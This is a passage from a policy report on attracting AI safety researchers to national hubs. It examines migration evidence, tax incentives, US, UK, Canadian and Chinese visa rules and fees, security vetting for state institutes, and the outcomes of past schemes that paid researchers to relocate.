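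Other economists still find that inventors benefit from one another. *Marshall meets Bartik* (Murata and Nakajima, 2026) uses differences in state taxes to isolate part of the movement of top inventors within the United States, and finds that their arrival affects how many patents local inventors produce. This is closer to a hub's situation than Moretti's question because it concerns how a few outstanding arrivals affect the people already there.

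Distance from a cluster may also matter less when a researcher's employer has staff there. Most American inventors work for firms that have inventors in several clusters. In *Innovation Spillovers Across U.S. Tech Clusters*, Giroud, Liu and Mueller find that growth in one cluster raises productivity in others where the same firms operate, however far apart the clusters are. A researcher in the London or Zurich office of an American AI company might benefit from the company's work in San Francisco in the same way. The UK institute's San Francisco office could do something similar for its staff in London. A small institute with no such links would lose more by being far from a cluster.

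None of these studies measures safety research, much of which never leads to a patent. Even so, the failure of Moretti's two tests is mildly encouraging for small hubs, because it weakens the case that good researchers will do less work if they leave Berkeley. Researchers still have other reasons to live there, such as the wide choice of employers.

### How much does money matter?

For over 30 years, Denmark has offered foreigners a large tax cut, which makes it possible to measure how they respond. In *Migration and Wage Effects of Taxing Top Earners*, Kleven, Landais and colleagues (2013) studied the scheme with records of the whole Danish population since 1980. The scheme applied to people who signed a contract to work in Denmark after 1 June 1991 and had not been resident there for tax purposes in the previous three years. For up to three years, they paid a flat rate of about 30% on their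 earnings, instead of the roughly 55% they would have paid on average. To qualify, most had to earn more than 99% of people working in Denmark, or about €103,000 a year in 2009.

Foreigners who earned slightly too little to qualify for the scheme paid ordinary tax but faced the same Danish economy, climate and immigration rules as those who earned slightly more, so they served as a comparison group. After the scheme began, the number of foreigners above the earnings threshold doubled relative to the number just below it. The effect built up over about five years and then remained stable.

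Economists measure this response as an elasticity, which here is the percentage change in the number of foreigners when the share of earnings they keep rises by 1%. The tax cut raised that share from about 45% to 70%, so if it doubled the number of foreigners, the elasticity would be ln 2 ÷ ln(70/45), or about 1.6. The study's own estimates are between 1.5 and 2, which is very large for an effect of taxation.

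The scheme also gave a tax break to people who would have come anyway. Foreigners made up 7.5% of the top 0.5% of earners in Denmark, and Kleven and his co-authors estimate that they would have made up 4% without the scheme. This implies that about 47% of the foreigners with the tax break, (7.5 − 4) ÷ 7.5, were in Denmark because of it, and that the rest would have been there at the full rate. Even so, the reduced rate was close to the one that would raise the most revenue from highly paid foreigners, so the scheme was not necessarily expensive for Denmark. Other countries lost tax when their top earners moved to Denmark.

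Some of the benefit went to employers. Foreigners who qualified earned 5–10% less before tax than they would have without the scheme, and the earnings of those who stayed after their three years rose sharply when the tax break ended. A safety institute might similarly be able to offer a somewhat lower salary to recruits who pay less tax.

The Danish result is hard to apply to AI safety. Researchers could qualify for the policy, which Danes call the Researchers' Tax Scheme, without earning €103,000, but Kleven and colleagues left them out of the analysis. The doubling therefore applies to managers, engineers and other highly paid employees. A safety researcher at a frontier AI company might respond much as they did, but a postdoc might not, since a tax cut is worth less on a small salary and the next job matters more.

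The size of the country also matters. Denmark had few highly paid foreigners to begin with, so a modest number of arrivals doubled the total. The elasticity would probably be lower in a country with more of them, according to the study. Most safety hubs also start from a small base, so even a large percentage increase would add few people. If a hub that attracts ten foreign researchers raised their take-home pay by 20%, the Danish elasticities imply that it would attract 13 or 14 instead, and it would have to pay the higher amount to all of them.

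Danes who had lived abroad for at least three years could also use the scheme, but they responded much less than foreigners did. This fits the GlobSci finding that fewer than one in five returning scientists considered better pay an important reason for going home. A government that wants its own citizens back should probably fund suitable posts before it offers tax breaks.

### AI researchers who have settled in the United States

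The United States employs more AI researchers than any other country, so it is the obvious place for other countries to recruit from. The best evidence on whether these researchers leave is about people from China. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, tracked 100 researchers who had taken their first degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions in 2019. All 100 were part of a sample of 675 researchers who had papers accepted that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 worked for Chinese companies or universities, and 3 were in other countries.

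The 87% found in the follow-up is close to the historical rate. Sheehan and Zhuang put the long-term stay rate of Chinese researchers who come to the United States for a doctorate at around 90%. With only 100 people in the follow-up, the true rate could be anywhere between about 79% and 92%, so the result does not show that retention has fallen. The two groups also differ slightly, as some of the 100 may have come after finishing their doctorates. Among all those who earn an American doctorate in computing or mathematics on a temporary visa, about three-quarters are still in the country ten years later, according to official figures.

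Only 13 in 100 of these researchers left over six years, although they had several reasons to go. From 2018 the American government restricted student visas and prosecuted some Chinese researchers, though many of the cases collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government. Meanwhile, Chinese companies and universities caught up with much of the best American research. Other countries should therefore not expect political trouble in Washington to bring them many established researchers. The follow-up ended in late 2025, so it cannot rule out a later change.

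Many of the 87 also became more settled over the period. Forty were professors at American universities and 41 worked for American companies, more than half of them at seven of the largest technology firms. Only six were still doctoral students or postdocs. A professor with a laboratory, or an engineer with company shares and children at school, gives up much more by moving than someone who has just graduated.

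The departures amount to about 2.3% a year. Technical safety employers headquartered in the Bay Area had 223 staff in the September 2025 list. If those staff left the United States at the same rate, about five would go each year, to all other countries combined. Three of the 100 Chinese researchers went to a country other than the United States or China. At that rate, about one of the 223 would move each year to a country that was neither the United States nor their own. These estimates are very rough, since safety researchers are younger on average than professors and come from many countries. Still, a hub planning to hire 20 established foreign researchers from California would probably need an unusually attractive offer.

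A hub has a better chance of attracting its own country's citizens, as most of the Chinese researchers who left went home. Even a few returning researchers can have a large effect. The ten who went back to China include Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models. Five others became professors at leading Chinese universities, where they can train many more people.

### How many still move to the United States

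Few researchers have been leaving the United States, but far fewer seem to be arriving than before. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, states that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the country has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. Lynch (2026) repeats both figures in *Inside the AI Index*, the university's summary of the report.

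The research chapter behind these claims charts net flow (arrivals minus departures) and does not separately count people moving to the United States. Net flow can fall much faster than arrivals. Suppose 1,000 researchers arrive and 500 leave in one year, and 500 arrive and 400 leave in the next. Arrivals fall by half, but net flow falls by 80%, from 500 to 100. If the headline percentages refer to net flow, as seems likely, they do not mean that four out of five people who would have moved to the United States in 2024 stayed away in 2025.

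The data come from the company Zeki, which has identified 658,000 people outside China who have contributed to AI research, datasets or new models. It tracks their careers from public information in 21 countries. The chapter gives net flow as a 12-month average. Every value in its chart is a whole number divided by 12, which suggests that these are monthly averages and that multiplying them by 12 gives the year's total. The table shows these totals for eight countries in 2025.

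| Country | People in the database | Average monthly net flow | Implied net flow for the year | As a share of people in the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | +26.0 | +312 | +0.14% |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | +5.2 | +62 | +0.18% |
| Switzerland | 9,980 | +0.25 | +3 | +0.03% |
| Germany | 48,520 | −2.4 | −29 | −0.06% |
| Australia | 14,540 | −1.75 | −21 | −0.14% |
| Singapore | 6,610 | −2.6 | −31 | −0.47% |
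| Canada | 31,450 | −7.1 | −85 | −0.27% |
| India | 50,460 | −16.9 | −203 | −0.40% |

American net flow peaked in 2022 at an average of 324.6 people a month, or almost 3,900 over the year. The fall to 312 is therefore very large, though the United States still gained more people than any other country. Britain came second, and its gain was slightly larger than America's relative to the number of AI researchers each country already had. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers per head of population, yet Switzerland gained almost nobody in 2025 and Singapore lost people. A country can have many researchers because it attracted or trained them years ago, even if it no longer attracts more.

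Part of the latest fall may disappear as people update their online profiles, which they are often slow to do after changing jobs. Until they do, Zeki assumes that they still live where they did before, so its data will have missed some of those who moved in 2025.

The database also has gaps that matter for a safety hub. China is not among the 21 countries. Those countries' net flows add up to almost zero, as they would if Zeki counted only moves between them. In that case, students who arrive from Beijing and researchers who return there would not affect the American figure. Zeki says it covers people in companies and academic institutions, so it may also miss someone who leaves a university for a state institute or a non-profit. Safety researchers are a tiny part of all AI researchers, so we can infer very little about them from Britain's net gain of 62 AI researchers of all kinds.

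### Why few leave although fewer arrive

High retention and falling arrivals can occur together because they involve different people. The Carnegie follow-up traced researchers who were already in the United States in 2019, whereas net flow in 2025 depends mainly on people who were deciding that year whether to move there.

Suppose a country has 1,000 foreign AI researchers and loses 2.3% of them a year, as in the Carnegie sample. The total grows by 77 in a year if 100 new ones arrive, but shrinks by 3 if only 20 do. In both cases, about 870 of the original 1,000 would still be there after six years. A country can therefore stop attracting foreign researchers long before a shortage of them becomes noticeable.

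Other figures from the same conference suggest that arrivals from China in particular have fallen. In 2019, 56% of the NeurIPS authors who took their first degree in China worked or studied at American institutions, and 37% at Chinese ones. By 2022, researchers from China made up nearly half of all authors in the sample, up from 29%. The share of all authors at Chinese institutions more than doubled to 28%, while the share at American institutions dropped from 59% to 42%. Sheehan and Zhuang infer that more of China's best AI researchers now stay in China, although the 2022 study does not give the exact proportion.

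Stanford HAI's AI Index suggests that most researchers who don't move to the United States stay where they are, which matters for other countries that hope to recruit them. Its policy chapter reports that both arrivals and departures are falling across regions, and that researchers increasingly remain in their own country or region. India is the clearest example. The United States has long been the main destination for Indian AI researchers, and as American gains have shrunk, so have India's losses. The chapter describes India as turning into a net importer of talent, although India still had the largest net loss of all 21 countries in 2025.

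If the researchers who no longer moved to the United States had gone to other rich countries, those countries' net inflow should have risen by hundreds or thousands a year. But Britain gained only a net 62 people in 2025, and Canada, which had attracted many around 2020, lost a net 85. There is no sign of a large group of researchers looking for a new destination, though some people may have chosen London over San Francisco.

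A hub might therefore gain more from keeping its own graduates than from competing for foreigners. An Indian or German student who would once have gone to the United States for a doctorate may now be willing to stay if they have a good supervisor at home and a job afterwards.

The most promising foreign recruits are people who have not yet settled anywhere. A hub can recruit them for a doctorate or a first postdoctoral post before they have a house, a laboratory or a partner with a local career. If they later behave like the researchers in the Carnegie sample, many will stay. The same attachments that make it hard to recruit a professor from Berkeley would then help the hub keep them. But people at this stage also care most about their next job. If the hub offers a three-year post in a city with no other safety employer, they may come but will have a reason to leave when the funding ends.

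## How much do visas, citizenship rules and security vetting matter?

Visa rules affect whether foreign researchers move and which employers can hire them. American universities can sponsor a researcher at any time of year, while companies compete for a limited number of visas and may soon owe more than $100,000 for each. Britain has begun to refund visa costs, but its two main schemes cover only certain companies. Researchers who want to join a state institute may also face citizenship rules or security vetting, and a faster visa does not shorten the vetting.

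### Routes into the United States

Most foreign scientists in the United States first arrive as students. *Closing America's Front Door* (O'Brien, 2026) describes the usual sequence: a student visa, one to three years of work under Optional Practical Training (OPT), an H-1B visa, and then a green card (permanent residence). The government has to approve every step.

The H-1B is a temporary visa for specialist jobs that require a degree. Most companies compete for 65,000 places a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from American universities. They register candidates in March, and those selected can start work in October. Since February 2026 the draw has favoured candidates with higher wages, according to *Understanding the $100,000 H-1B Fee*, a guide by the immigration firm Envoy Global. This should help frontier AI companies, which pay well. But a researcher abroad who receives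 a company's offer in April has missed that year's registration, so even if she is selected in the next draw, she will start 18 months after the offer.

Universities and non-profit or government research organisations are exempt from the limit and can apply at any time. Berkeley could hire the same researcher without waiting for the draw, and so could a non-profit such as METR if officials accept that it is a research organisation. Neufeld (2025) argues that this exemption makes universities a "default sanctuary" for immigrants who might otherwise join a company. It gives a foreign AI safety postdoc a reason to stay at a university even if she would do more useful work at a start-up.

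The O-1 visa, for people with "extraordinary ability", has no annual limit. A scientist can demonstrate this ability with at least three of eight kinds of evidence, such as published articles, reviewing other people's work or a high salary. An employer or agent has to apply, and for an extra fee of just under $3,000 the immigration service responds within 15 working days. An established safety researcher may find the O-1 quicker and more certain than the H-1B, but someone who has just finished a first fellowship would usually struggle to qualify.

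Some researchers can also apply for a green card without an employer if they have extraordinary ability or their work is in the national interest. The wait depends heavily on country of birth, since people born in any one country can normally receive only 7% of the cards each year. People born in India have waited more than ten years in the main category for those with advanced degrees.

In May 2026 the immigration service made the final step less predictable with a memorandum that described applying from inside the United States as an extraordinary benefit. This suggested that many applicants would have to leave the country to complete the process. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, officials played this down eight days later but left individual officers free to decide who must go abroad. The National Immigration Forum reports that officials also reassured applicants whose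 work brings economic benefit or serves the national interest. Many safety researchers could argue that their work does so, but they could not be sure an officer would agree.

### What happened to the $100,000 fee?

On 19 September 2025 President Trump signed a proclamation that required employers to pay $100,000 for certain new H-1B workers. The fee applied mainly to people outside the United States who did not already have an H-1B visa. A company could still hire a foreign Stanford graduate without paying if officials approved the change of visa status inside the country. The American Institute of Physics points out that universities had no general exemption. The government could waive the fee in the national interest, but only in what it called "extraordinarily rare" circumstances.

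Courts disagreed about whether the fee was lawful. A federal court in Washington upheld it in December 2025, according to CUPA-HR, an association for university personnel staff, but one in Massachusetts struck it down on 8 June 2026. The government briefly regained permission to charge it on 12 June, as the University of Michigan (2026) told its staff. On 24 July, an appeals court refused to suspend the Massachusetts ruling, according to Reuters' *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* (2026).

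As of November 2026, the immigration service was not collecting the fee. But in September Trump extended the proclamation for another year, and the government's appeal is still pending, so the fee could return.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has proposed a different fee, on a different legal basis, in *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026). The two fees would have different effects on employers of safety researchers.

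| | Fee announced in September 2025 | Fee proposed in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $100,000 | $103,265 |
| Position in late 2026 | Blocked, with an appeal pending | Proposed, not in force |
| Company hiring from abroad | Pays | Pays |
| Company hiring a foreign graduate already in the country | Usually exempt | Pays |
| University hiring from abroad | Pays | Exempt |
| Employer extending an existing H-1B | Exempt | Exempt |

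The proposed fee would be better than the original for universities and research non-profits, but much worse for companies, because they could no longer avoid it by hiring foreign students from American universities. If an employer spread $103,265 over an initial three-year visa, it would pay about $34,400 a year, or 14–20% of the salary in Google DeepMind's advertisement for safety researchers in the United States. A frontier AI company could afford this for someone it particularly wanted, but a small safety start-up would find it much harder.

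DHS expects the fee to raise about $8.8 billion a year, according to Bureaucracy Times' *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026). At $103,265 per petition, that means about 85,000 petitions, the entire annual quota. DHS therefore assumes that employers would fill every place despite the price. That looks optimistic, because employers paid the 2025 fee for only a little over 700 approved petitions, although that fee applied to fewer people.

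The same official figures, reported in Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026), include a 97% fall in new H-1B applications at American consulates between the 2025 and 2027 fiscal years. The government published the figure before the 2027 fiscal year began on 1 October 2026, so it cannot compare two full years. It also exaggerates the loss of workers, because many employers could instead hire foreigners already in the country. The share of registrations for people with advanced American degrees rose from 45.1% to 66.1%, which is consistent with employers doing so, though the new wage-based draw may also have contributed.

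Another proposal would make it harder for students to stay. DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026), published in October, would charge $70,000 for a student's first period of OPT and $30,000 for any later one. O'Brien says universities would have to pay, and expects charges of this size to "essentially destroy" the programme. He works for the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours more skilled immigration, but the amounts make his prediction plausible. If both proposals took effect, the new fees would total $203,265 for a graduate who used three years of OPT and then obtained an H-1B at a company, while there would be none for a graduate who went straight to a university post on an H-1B.

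Students may also need to extend their permission to stay before they finish a doctorate, because in July 2026 DHS replaced admission for the full length of a course with fixed terms, according to Law360's *DHS Finalizes Fixed Admission Terms For Foreign Students*. These changes could affect whether today's students later found companies and non-profits. Neufeld (2026) testified to Congress that over 70% of the immigrant founders of leading American AI start-ups first came on student visas.

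### Britain's visas and refunds

The Global Talent visa is Britain's main route for established and promising researchers. Applicants can qualify through a prestigious prize, an approved academic post or fellowship, or endorsement by a body such as the Royal Society. Holders can change employer without applying for a new visa, which is useful in a field with many short contracts. Applications from abroad normally take about three weeks once any endorsement is in place.

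At 2025 rates, a Global Talent visa application cost £766, and adults also paid a health surcharge of £1,035 for each year of the visa. A five-year visa therefore cost £5,941, and a partner would pay the same again. Most of the money is due before the researcher receives a British salary. Times Higher Education's *UK to reimburse visa fees for AI and quantum researchers* (2026) mentions research that found the visa more expensive than its equivalents in other leading science nations.

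The Treasury promised in January 2026 to refund visa fees for "select trailblazers in deep tech sectors" and for recruits to promising companies, according to Bloomberg's *UK Seeks to Ease Global Talent Visas as Reeves Heads to Davos* (2026). Times Higher Education reported that AI academics could be among those to benefit. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described a "dedicated AI stream" in City AM's *AI minister promises UK visa fast-track for global talent*. But the UK still has no separate AI visa, and the two schemes that followed are for companies.

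The more generous scheme is for start-ups backed by Sovereign AI, a £500 million government investment fund. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, each can have up to ten visas paid for, with decisions in one working day. The firm estimates the cost at £3,000 to £14,000 per person. Even at the highest price, ten visas would cost £140,000, which is small compared with the fund's minimum investment of £1 million in each company. Under the terms of the fund's *Sovereign AI Visa Reimbursement Scheme*, a limited number of other companies it supports can also apply. The government refunds the money only after the recruit has started work, so somebody else has to pay first.

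The second scheme, launched in June, is for fast-growing companies in certain sectors. They can claim up to £5,000 for each recruit and their dependants, and up to £25,000 a year in total, according to Kingsley Napley (2026), another law firm. But the consultancy Vialto Partners notes that employers still have to pay the health surcharge. At 2025 rates, the surcharge made up 87% of the cost of a five-year Global Talent visa, so the refund for one adult would have been £766, far below the £5,000 maximum.

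Neither scheme covers universities, charities or the UK institute, which leaves out much of Britain's safety field, including its largest public employer. A safety company could benefit if Sovereign AI supported it or if it met the growth conditions. The excluded employers can pay a recruit's visa costs themselves, or use a grant that allows it, but they cannot claim the money back under these schemes. The Campaign for Science and Engineering's *The UK must lower immigration costs for all researchers* accordingly treats the January announcement as a tentative first step.

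For someone who takes home £60,000 a year, a full refund of a £14,000 five-year visa is worth £2,800 a year, or 4.7% of take-home pay. If researchers responded as highly paid foreigners did to Denmark's tax cut, the refund would attract 7–9% more people than would have come anyway. If the visa cost £3,000, the increase would be about 2%. The effect could be larger for a postdoc with no savings, for whom the difficulty of paying in advance may matter more than the total.

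### Faster routes to Canada and China

Canada has tried to attract people made insecure by American visa rules. Its Budget 2025 promised a faster immigration route for H-1B holders and C$1.7 billion to recruit researchers. The immigration department also announced 14-day decisions for doctoral students applying from abroad and, from January 2026, exempted master's and doctoral students at public universities from its limit on study permits. The offer to doctoral students may be more useful to a safety hub in Montreal or Toronto than the H-1B route, since these students have not yet settled elsewhere.

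An earlier Canadian offer showed that demand exists. In July 2023 the government offered 10,000 open work permits to H-1B holders in the United States, and applications reached the limit within two days. An open permit lets its holder work for almost any employer, whereas an H-1B holder needs each new employer to file a petition. But applying was much easier than moving, and some applicants probably wanted a fallback in case they lost their American job.

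China introduced its K visa on 1 October 2025 for young foreigners with a background in science and technology. Unlike most work visas, it does not require an invitation from an employer. Applicants need at least a bachelor's degree in a relevant subject from a recognised institution, or a teaching or research post at one. When the visa opened, the government had published little about age limits or what work holders could do. The visa makes a first visit easier, but a foreign safety researcher would still need to find a Chinese group working on AI safety and, in many cases, learn Chinese.

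### What do researchers and employers do when visas are hard to get?

Many foreign AI researchers have difficulty with the American immigration system, but most appear to stay despite it, judging by the official stay rates. In *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent* (2020), Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot surveyed people who had recently earned AI doctorates at American universities. About 60% of the non-citizen respondents living in the United States reported serious difficulties with immigration. The survey asked about their experience, so it cannot show how many would have chosen differently under easier rules.

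The $100,000 fee can't explain most of the decline in American recruitment either. Stanford HAI reported an 80% fall for the latest year. If that figure refers to net flow, about two-thirds of the decline since the 2022 peak happened before Trump returned to office. The fee was in force for only about the last three months of 2025.

Employers respond to visa shortages too. In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, the economist Britta Glennon examined what American multinationals did when they could not get enough H-1B visas. The annual limit fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004, which hurt firms more if they relied heavily on the visa. She compared how these firms' workforces abroad changed afterwards with how other firms' did. She also used later visa lotteries, in which some firms lost more applications than others by chance.

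In both comparisons, firms with fewer visas hired more people abroad, especially in Canada, India and China. On average, they added less than one employee abroad for each visa they lost. The most international firms, which could move work easily because they already had offices in other countries, added about 0.9.

Frontier AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI can now likewise offer a researcher a job in London if they cannot bring that person to San Francisco. Britain could then gain a safety researcher without spending anything on recruitment, though the UK institute might have to compete with the company for the same person. A country without such an office would gain nothing from the American restriction. Glennon's evidence covers all kinds of skilled work, so it gives no reliable estimate of how many safety posts would move.

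A visa rule can also force researchers to leave after training. Foreign students with Fulbright scholarships usually have to spend two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B visa or a green card. In *How Important Is U.S. Location for Research in Science?*, Kahn and MacGarvie compared a few hundred US-trained scientists, some with Fulbrights and others from similar doctoral programmes who were not subject to the return rule. The comparison helps to separate the effect of leaving from the possibility that less successful scientists leave more often, because the rule pushed Fulbright scientists abroad whatever their career prospects.

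Kahn and MacGarvie found that scientists from poorer countries produced less influential research when they were outside the United States, but found no such loss for those from rich countries. This is encouraging for hubs in countries such as Britain, Canada and Germany, since a researcher who cannot stay in the United States may do equally good work there. But the scientists studied worked in established fields with university departments in many countries. An AI safety researcher sent home to a country with no supervisor or employer in the field might have to change subject.

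### Citizenship and vetting in state institutes

A visa lets a researcher work in a country, but a state institute there can still refuse to employ her because of her nationality. The UK institute, AISI, has avoided this problem for most of its research posts. Its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, states that it sponsors visas and can hire people of almost all nationalities for technical roles.

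Non-technical roles follow the civil service's nationality rules. A Canadian or Indian policy analyst can qualify through Commonwealth citizenship, while an American normally needs to have permanent residence in Britain or meet another criterion. The institute can therefore recruit Americans more easily for technical work, such as testing models, than for non-technical work, such as advising ministers about the results.

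Security vetting is a separate obstacle. The Counter Terrorism Check and Security Clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and Developed Vetting, the most intensive check, usually requires ten. Some roles need no vetting, so a foreign researcher can start them as soon as she has a visa. But if she arrives in January 2027, she will not normally be eligible for Security Clearance until January 2029, which leaves at most a year of a three-year contract for work that requires it.

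The residence rule can also affect British citizens. Someone who has spent the past five years at a laboratory in Berkeley needs no visa to come home, but may lack the recent residence that vetting requires. A British hub might otherwise find such people relatively easy to recruit, since many scientists return to their own country for family reasons.

By contrast, foreign staff at Google DeepMind in London may already have lived in Britain long enough to be vetted. For posts that need immediate clearance, vetting therefore favours researchers already in the country.

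Australia's institute was stricter in its first recruitment round, which accepted only citizens, even for scientists and engineers. Immigrants normally need at least four years of lawful residence before they can become citizens. The GlobSci survey found that Australia relies heavily on scientists from abroad. Many of them have probably become citizens, but the rule could still exclude a substantial share of the country's researchers, as well as foreigners overseas.

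### How far can a visa attract researchers or keep them away?

An easy visa works best for people who already want to come and have somewhere to work. Britain introduced a Scale-up visa in August 2022 to help growing companies recruit, but Kingsley Napley calls it "disastrously underused". Canada's 2023 permits ran out almost immediately because thousands of skilled workers nearby had insecure visas and Canada has a large labour market. AI safety offers far fewer jobs. If a city's only safety employer has two vacancies, a visa issued in one day will not bring in a third researcher unless that person can find other work.

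Restrictions can affect recruitment more than refunding visa fees does. A refund might add one researcher to ten who were coming anyway, whereas a citizens-only rule would exclude all ten if they were foreign. High fees for companies have an effect between these two. They discourage smaller employers and people who have not yet arrived, but a frontier AI company can pay them, use the O-1 visa or hire in another country. Higher fees for newcomers give researchers who already have US permanent residence little reason to leave.

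The new restrictions give hubs outside America more reason to recruit foreign students and recent graduates in America, who can no longer count on staying. A government could offer them a visa that lasts beyond their first contract and lets them change employer. Those who join a state institute could start with research that needs no clearance while they build up the years of residence that clearance requires.

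## Do schemes that pay researchers to come work?

Schemes that pay researchers to move bring in some who would not otherwise have come, especially people without a secure post elsewhere. The effect tends to fade unless a lasting job follows the grant. This evidence comes from older programmes in China, Switzerland, Germany, Canada and the European Union, which covered science in general. Governments began several new recruitment drives in 2025, but there is no clear sign that any has recruited an AI safety researcher. Canada's new professors will not start until July 2027.

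### China's Young Thousand Talents

China set up Young Thousand Talents in 2010 for scientists under 40 who were working overseas. *Bootstrapping Science?* (Ash, Cai and colleagues, 2024) counted 3,589 people whom the programme selected between 2011 and 2017. Each received a $75,000 bonus and could get $154,000 to $460,000 for research. Almost all the scientists who used the programme were Chinese and returning home, according to Physics World's *Participants of China's Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost*.

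In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang studied the first four cohorts of recruits, comparing 399 scientists who accepted an offer with 73 who declined one. The table shows how the two groups differed beforehand, according to *Evaluating the Success of China’s “Young Thousand Talents” STEM Recruitment Program*, a summary by SCCEI, a research centre at Stanford University.

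| Before the offer | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Held a faculty post overseas | 14% | 89% |
| Research grants per year | $4,439 | $30,365 |
| Rank by output among young US-based scientists with Chinese surnames | Top 15% | Top 10% |

The programme had judged both groups good enough for an offer, so comparing them shows fairly well whom the money could persuade. Those who declined were somewhat more productive, but the two groups differed far more in the jobs they held. Most of those who declined already had a faculty post, while most of those who accepted worked in someone else's laboratory. A national AI safety hub might likewise find it easier to recruit an experienced researcher working on someone else's project than the head of an established team, provided it can offer that researcher her own team.

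Shi and his co-authors matched each scientist recruited to China with one of similar education and early output who had stayed in academia abroad. The recruits went on to publish 27% more papers overall and 2.4 times as many as last author, the position that usually goes to the head of the laboratory. When the team adjusted for funding and the number of staff, that ratio fell to 1.4, so much of the gain came from having the money and people to run a group. The gain was largest in chemistry and the life sciences, which need expensive laboratories.

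Matching can only account for what evaluators can observe. A scientist who badly wants to run her own laboratory may be more likely both to accept the offer and to publish a lot afterwards, but her publication record as a postdoc would not reveal that desire.

Ash and colleagues found a less favourable result for the same programme. They matched recruits with other scientists on 60 characteristics, including the trend in each person's output before the move. Recruits published less than their matches for about three years and more after that, so the two groups published roughly the same amount over six years. An evaluation's result would therefore depend on which of those years it covered.

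AI safety researchers might recover faster than chemists, since they don't have to rebuild a laboratory. But they would still need to hire staff, arrange computing and perhaps negotiate access to models. A three-year dip would also do more harm in a field where the systems under study change every few months.

Neither study measures how many scientists returned to China because of the money, since neither team could tell who would have returned without it. Many scientists were returning in these years for other reasons, such as the growth of China's universities.

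### Grants that pay for a move

Applicants who narrowly missed a grant are a better guide to what would have happened without one. *Money to move* (Baruffaldi, Marino and Visentin, 2020) used such applicants to study a Swiss fellowship that pays postdocs to spend up to three years abroad. The study followed 1,132 people who applied between 2003 and 2011.

The team used a regression discontinuity design based on the grades that a committee gave each application. Applicants just above the cutoff should closely resemble those just below it, so a sudden difference in what they do next is probably due to the grant. The chance of an award jumped from 11% to 78% between one grade and the next. Because some applicants below the cutoff won grants and some above it did not, the team scaled up the differences they saw. For example, if the share who went abroad were 30 percentage points higher just above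 the cutoff, the effect of the grant would be 30 ÷ (0.78 − 0.11), or about 45 points.

The estimated effect was 47 points in the first year. It had halved to 24 points five years after the start and was close to zero by the seventh year. Institutions abroad funded the researchers who stayed there.

About 95% of the winners went abroad, and roughly half of them (47 ÷ 95) would not have gone without the grant. This is approximate because the 47 points apply to applicants near the cutoff. The strongest applicants probably had more alternatives, so the share who needed the grant may have been lower among them. The committee also used only seven grades, which makes the comparison coarser than exact scores would.

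Winners published in more prestigious journals than they otherwise would have, but they did not publish more papers and were no more likely to be professors after five years. The European Union's Marie Curie fellowships had a similar effect on where people went. A study presented at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2024) used the cutoff for awards between 2007 and 2013 and found that a fellowship made researchers more likely to move to their chosen country, but found no consistent improvement in their publications or careers.

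Switzerland paid its researchers to go abroad and encouraged them to come back, so the fading effect was partly intended. A hub receiving researchers would want them to stay. A three-year fellowship could bring them in, but the Swiss result suggests that the hub would need jobs for them afterwards.

The EU designed another scheme, the Career Integration Grant, to help experienced researchers settle permanently in Europe. Marco Seeber and colleagues (2025) compared applicants who won one between 2011 and 2013 with those who were turned down. Winners had an 8.2% higher chance of settling in the host country, according to a summary of the study in the blog post *Does a career grant actually stop brain drain?* (2026). If that means percentage points, one additional researcher settled for about every 12 grants. The true effect may be smaller, because reviewers gave the money to the stronger applicants,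 who might have found a lasting post anyway.

The effect was concentrated among people with few other options: those without tenure, those moving to a less prestigious institution and those not returning to their own country. The last finding fits the GlobSci survey, in which scientists mostly gave family reasons for going home. Someone who has moved back to be near her parents will probably stay with or without a grant.

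### Professorships for leading researchers

Germany has tried to attract established scientists with much larger sums. Since 2008 the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation has awarded up to ten professorships a year, each with €3.5 million or €5 million over five years and a permanent post at a German university. Candidates must already have a permanent post abroad. *Star recruitment and internationalization effects* (Coda-Zabetta, Lissoni and Miguelez, 2024) reports that about half of the winners have been Germans coming home.

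In a 2017 survey of 50 winners, none said they would have moved to Germany without the award, and none planned to leave when the funding ended. Taken literally, these answers mean that the award was necessary for every move. But the foundation commissioned the survey, and people who have just received €5 million from it have little reason to say that less would have been enough. The answers are still plausible, because people with permanent posts seldom change country without a very good offer.

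The foundation also hoped that its professors would attract others. Coda-Zabetta and colleagues tested this with a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in foreign recruitment at departments that received a professor with the change at similar departments elsewhere. For example, if recruitment rose from four people a year to seven in the first group and from four to six in the second, the effect would be one extra recruit a year.

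They found that departments in the social sciences recruited more people from abroad after a Humboldt professor arrived, while those in health and the life sciences recruited fewer. They found no significant effect in the physical sciences, which include computer science in Scopus, the publication database they used. The team had no theoretical reason to expect this pattern, and some of it may be chance. These results give a government little reason to assume that one famous AI researcher will attract others.

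Canada Excellence Research Chairs, which began in 2008, each provide C$10 million over seven years, and the university has to match it. SSHRC/NSERC's *Evaluation of the Canada Excellence Research Chairs Program* (2020) compared 26 of these professors with holders of ordinary Canada Research Chairs, which pay at most C$200,000 a year. Before the award, the 26 had published 11 papers a year each, compared with about 6.6 for similar holders of the ordinary chairs. The programme therefore attracted unusually productive scientists.

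The larger awards did not make their holders' output grow faster. Their output rose by 22% after they took up the post, compared with 28% for comparable holders of ordinary chairs recruited from abroad and 31% for those already in Canada. The professors with the larger awards may have had less room to improve, and they were also setting up large teams. The evaluators could not directly measure how many would have come for a smaller award. University representatives and others told them that attracting researchers of this quality required awards of this size, but universities benefit from the awards.

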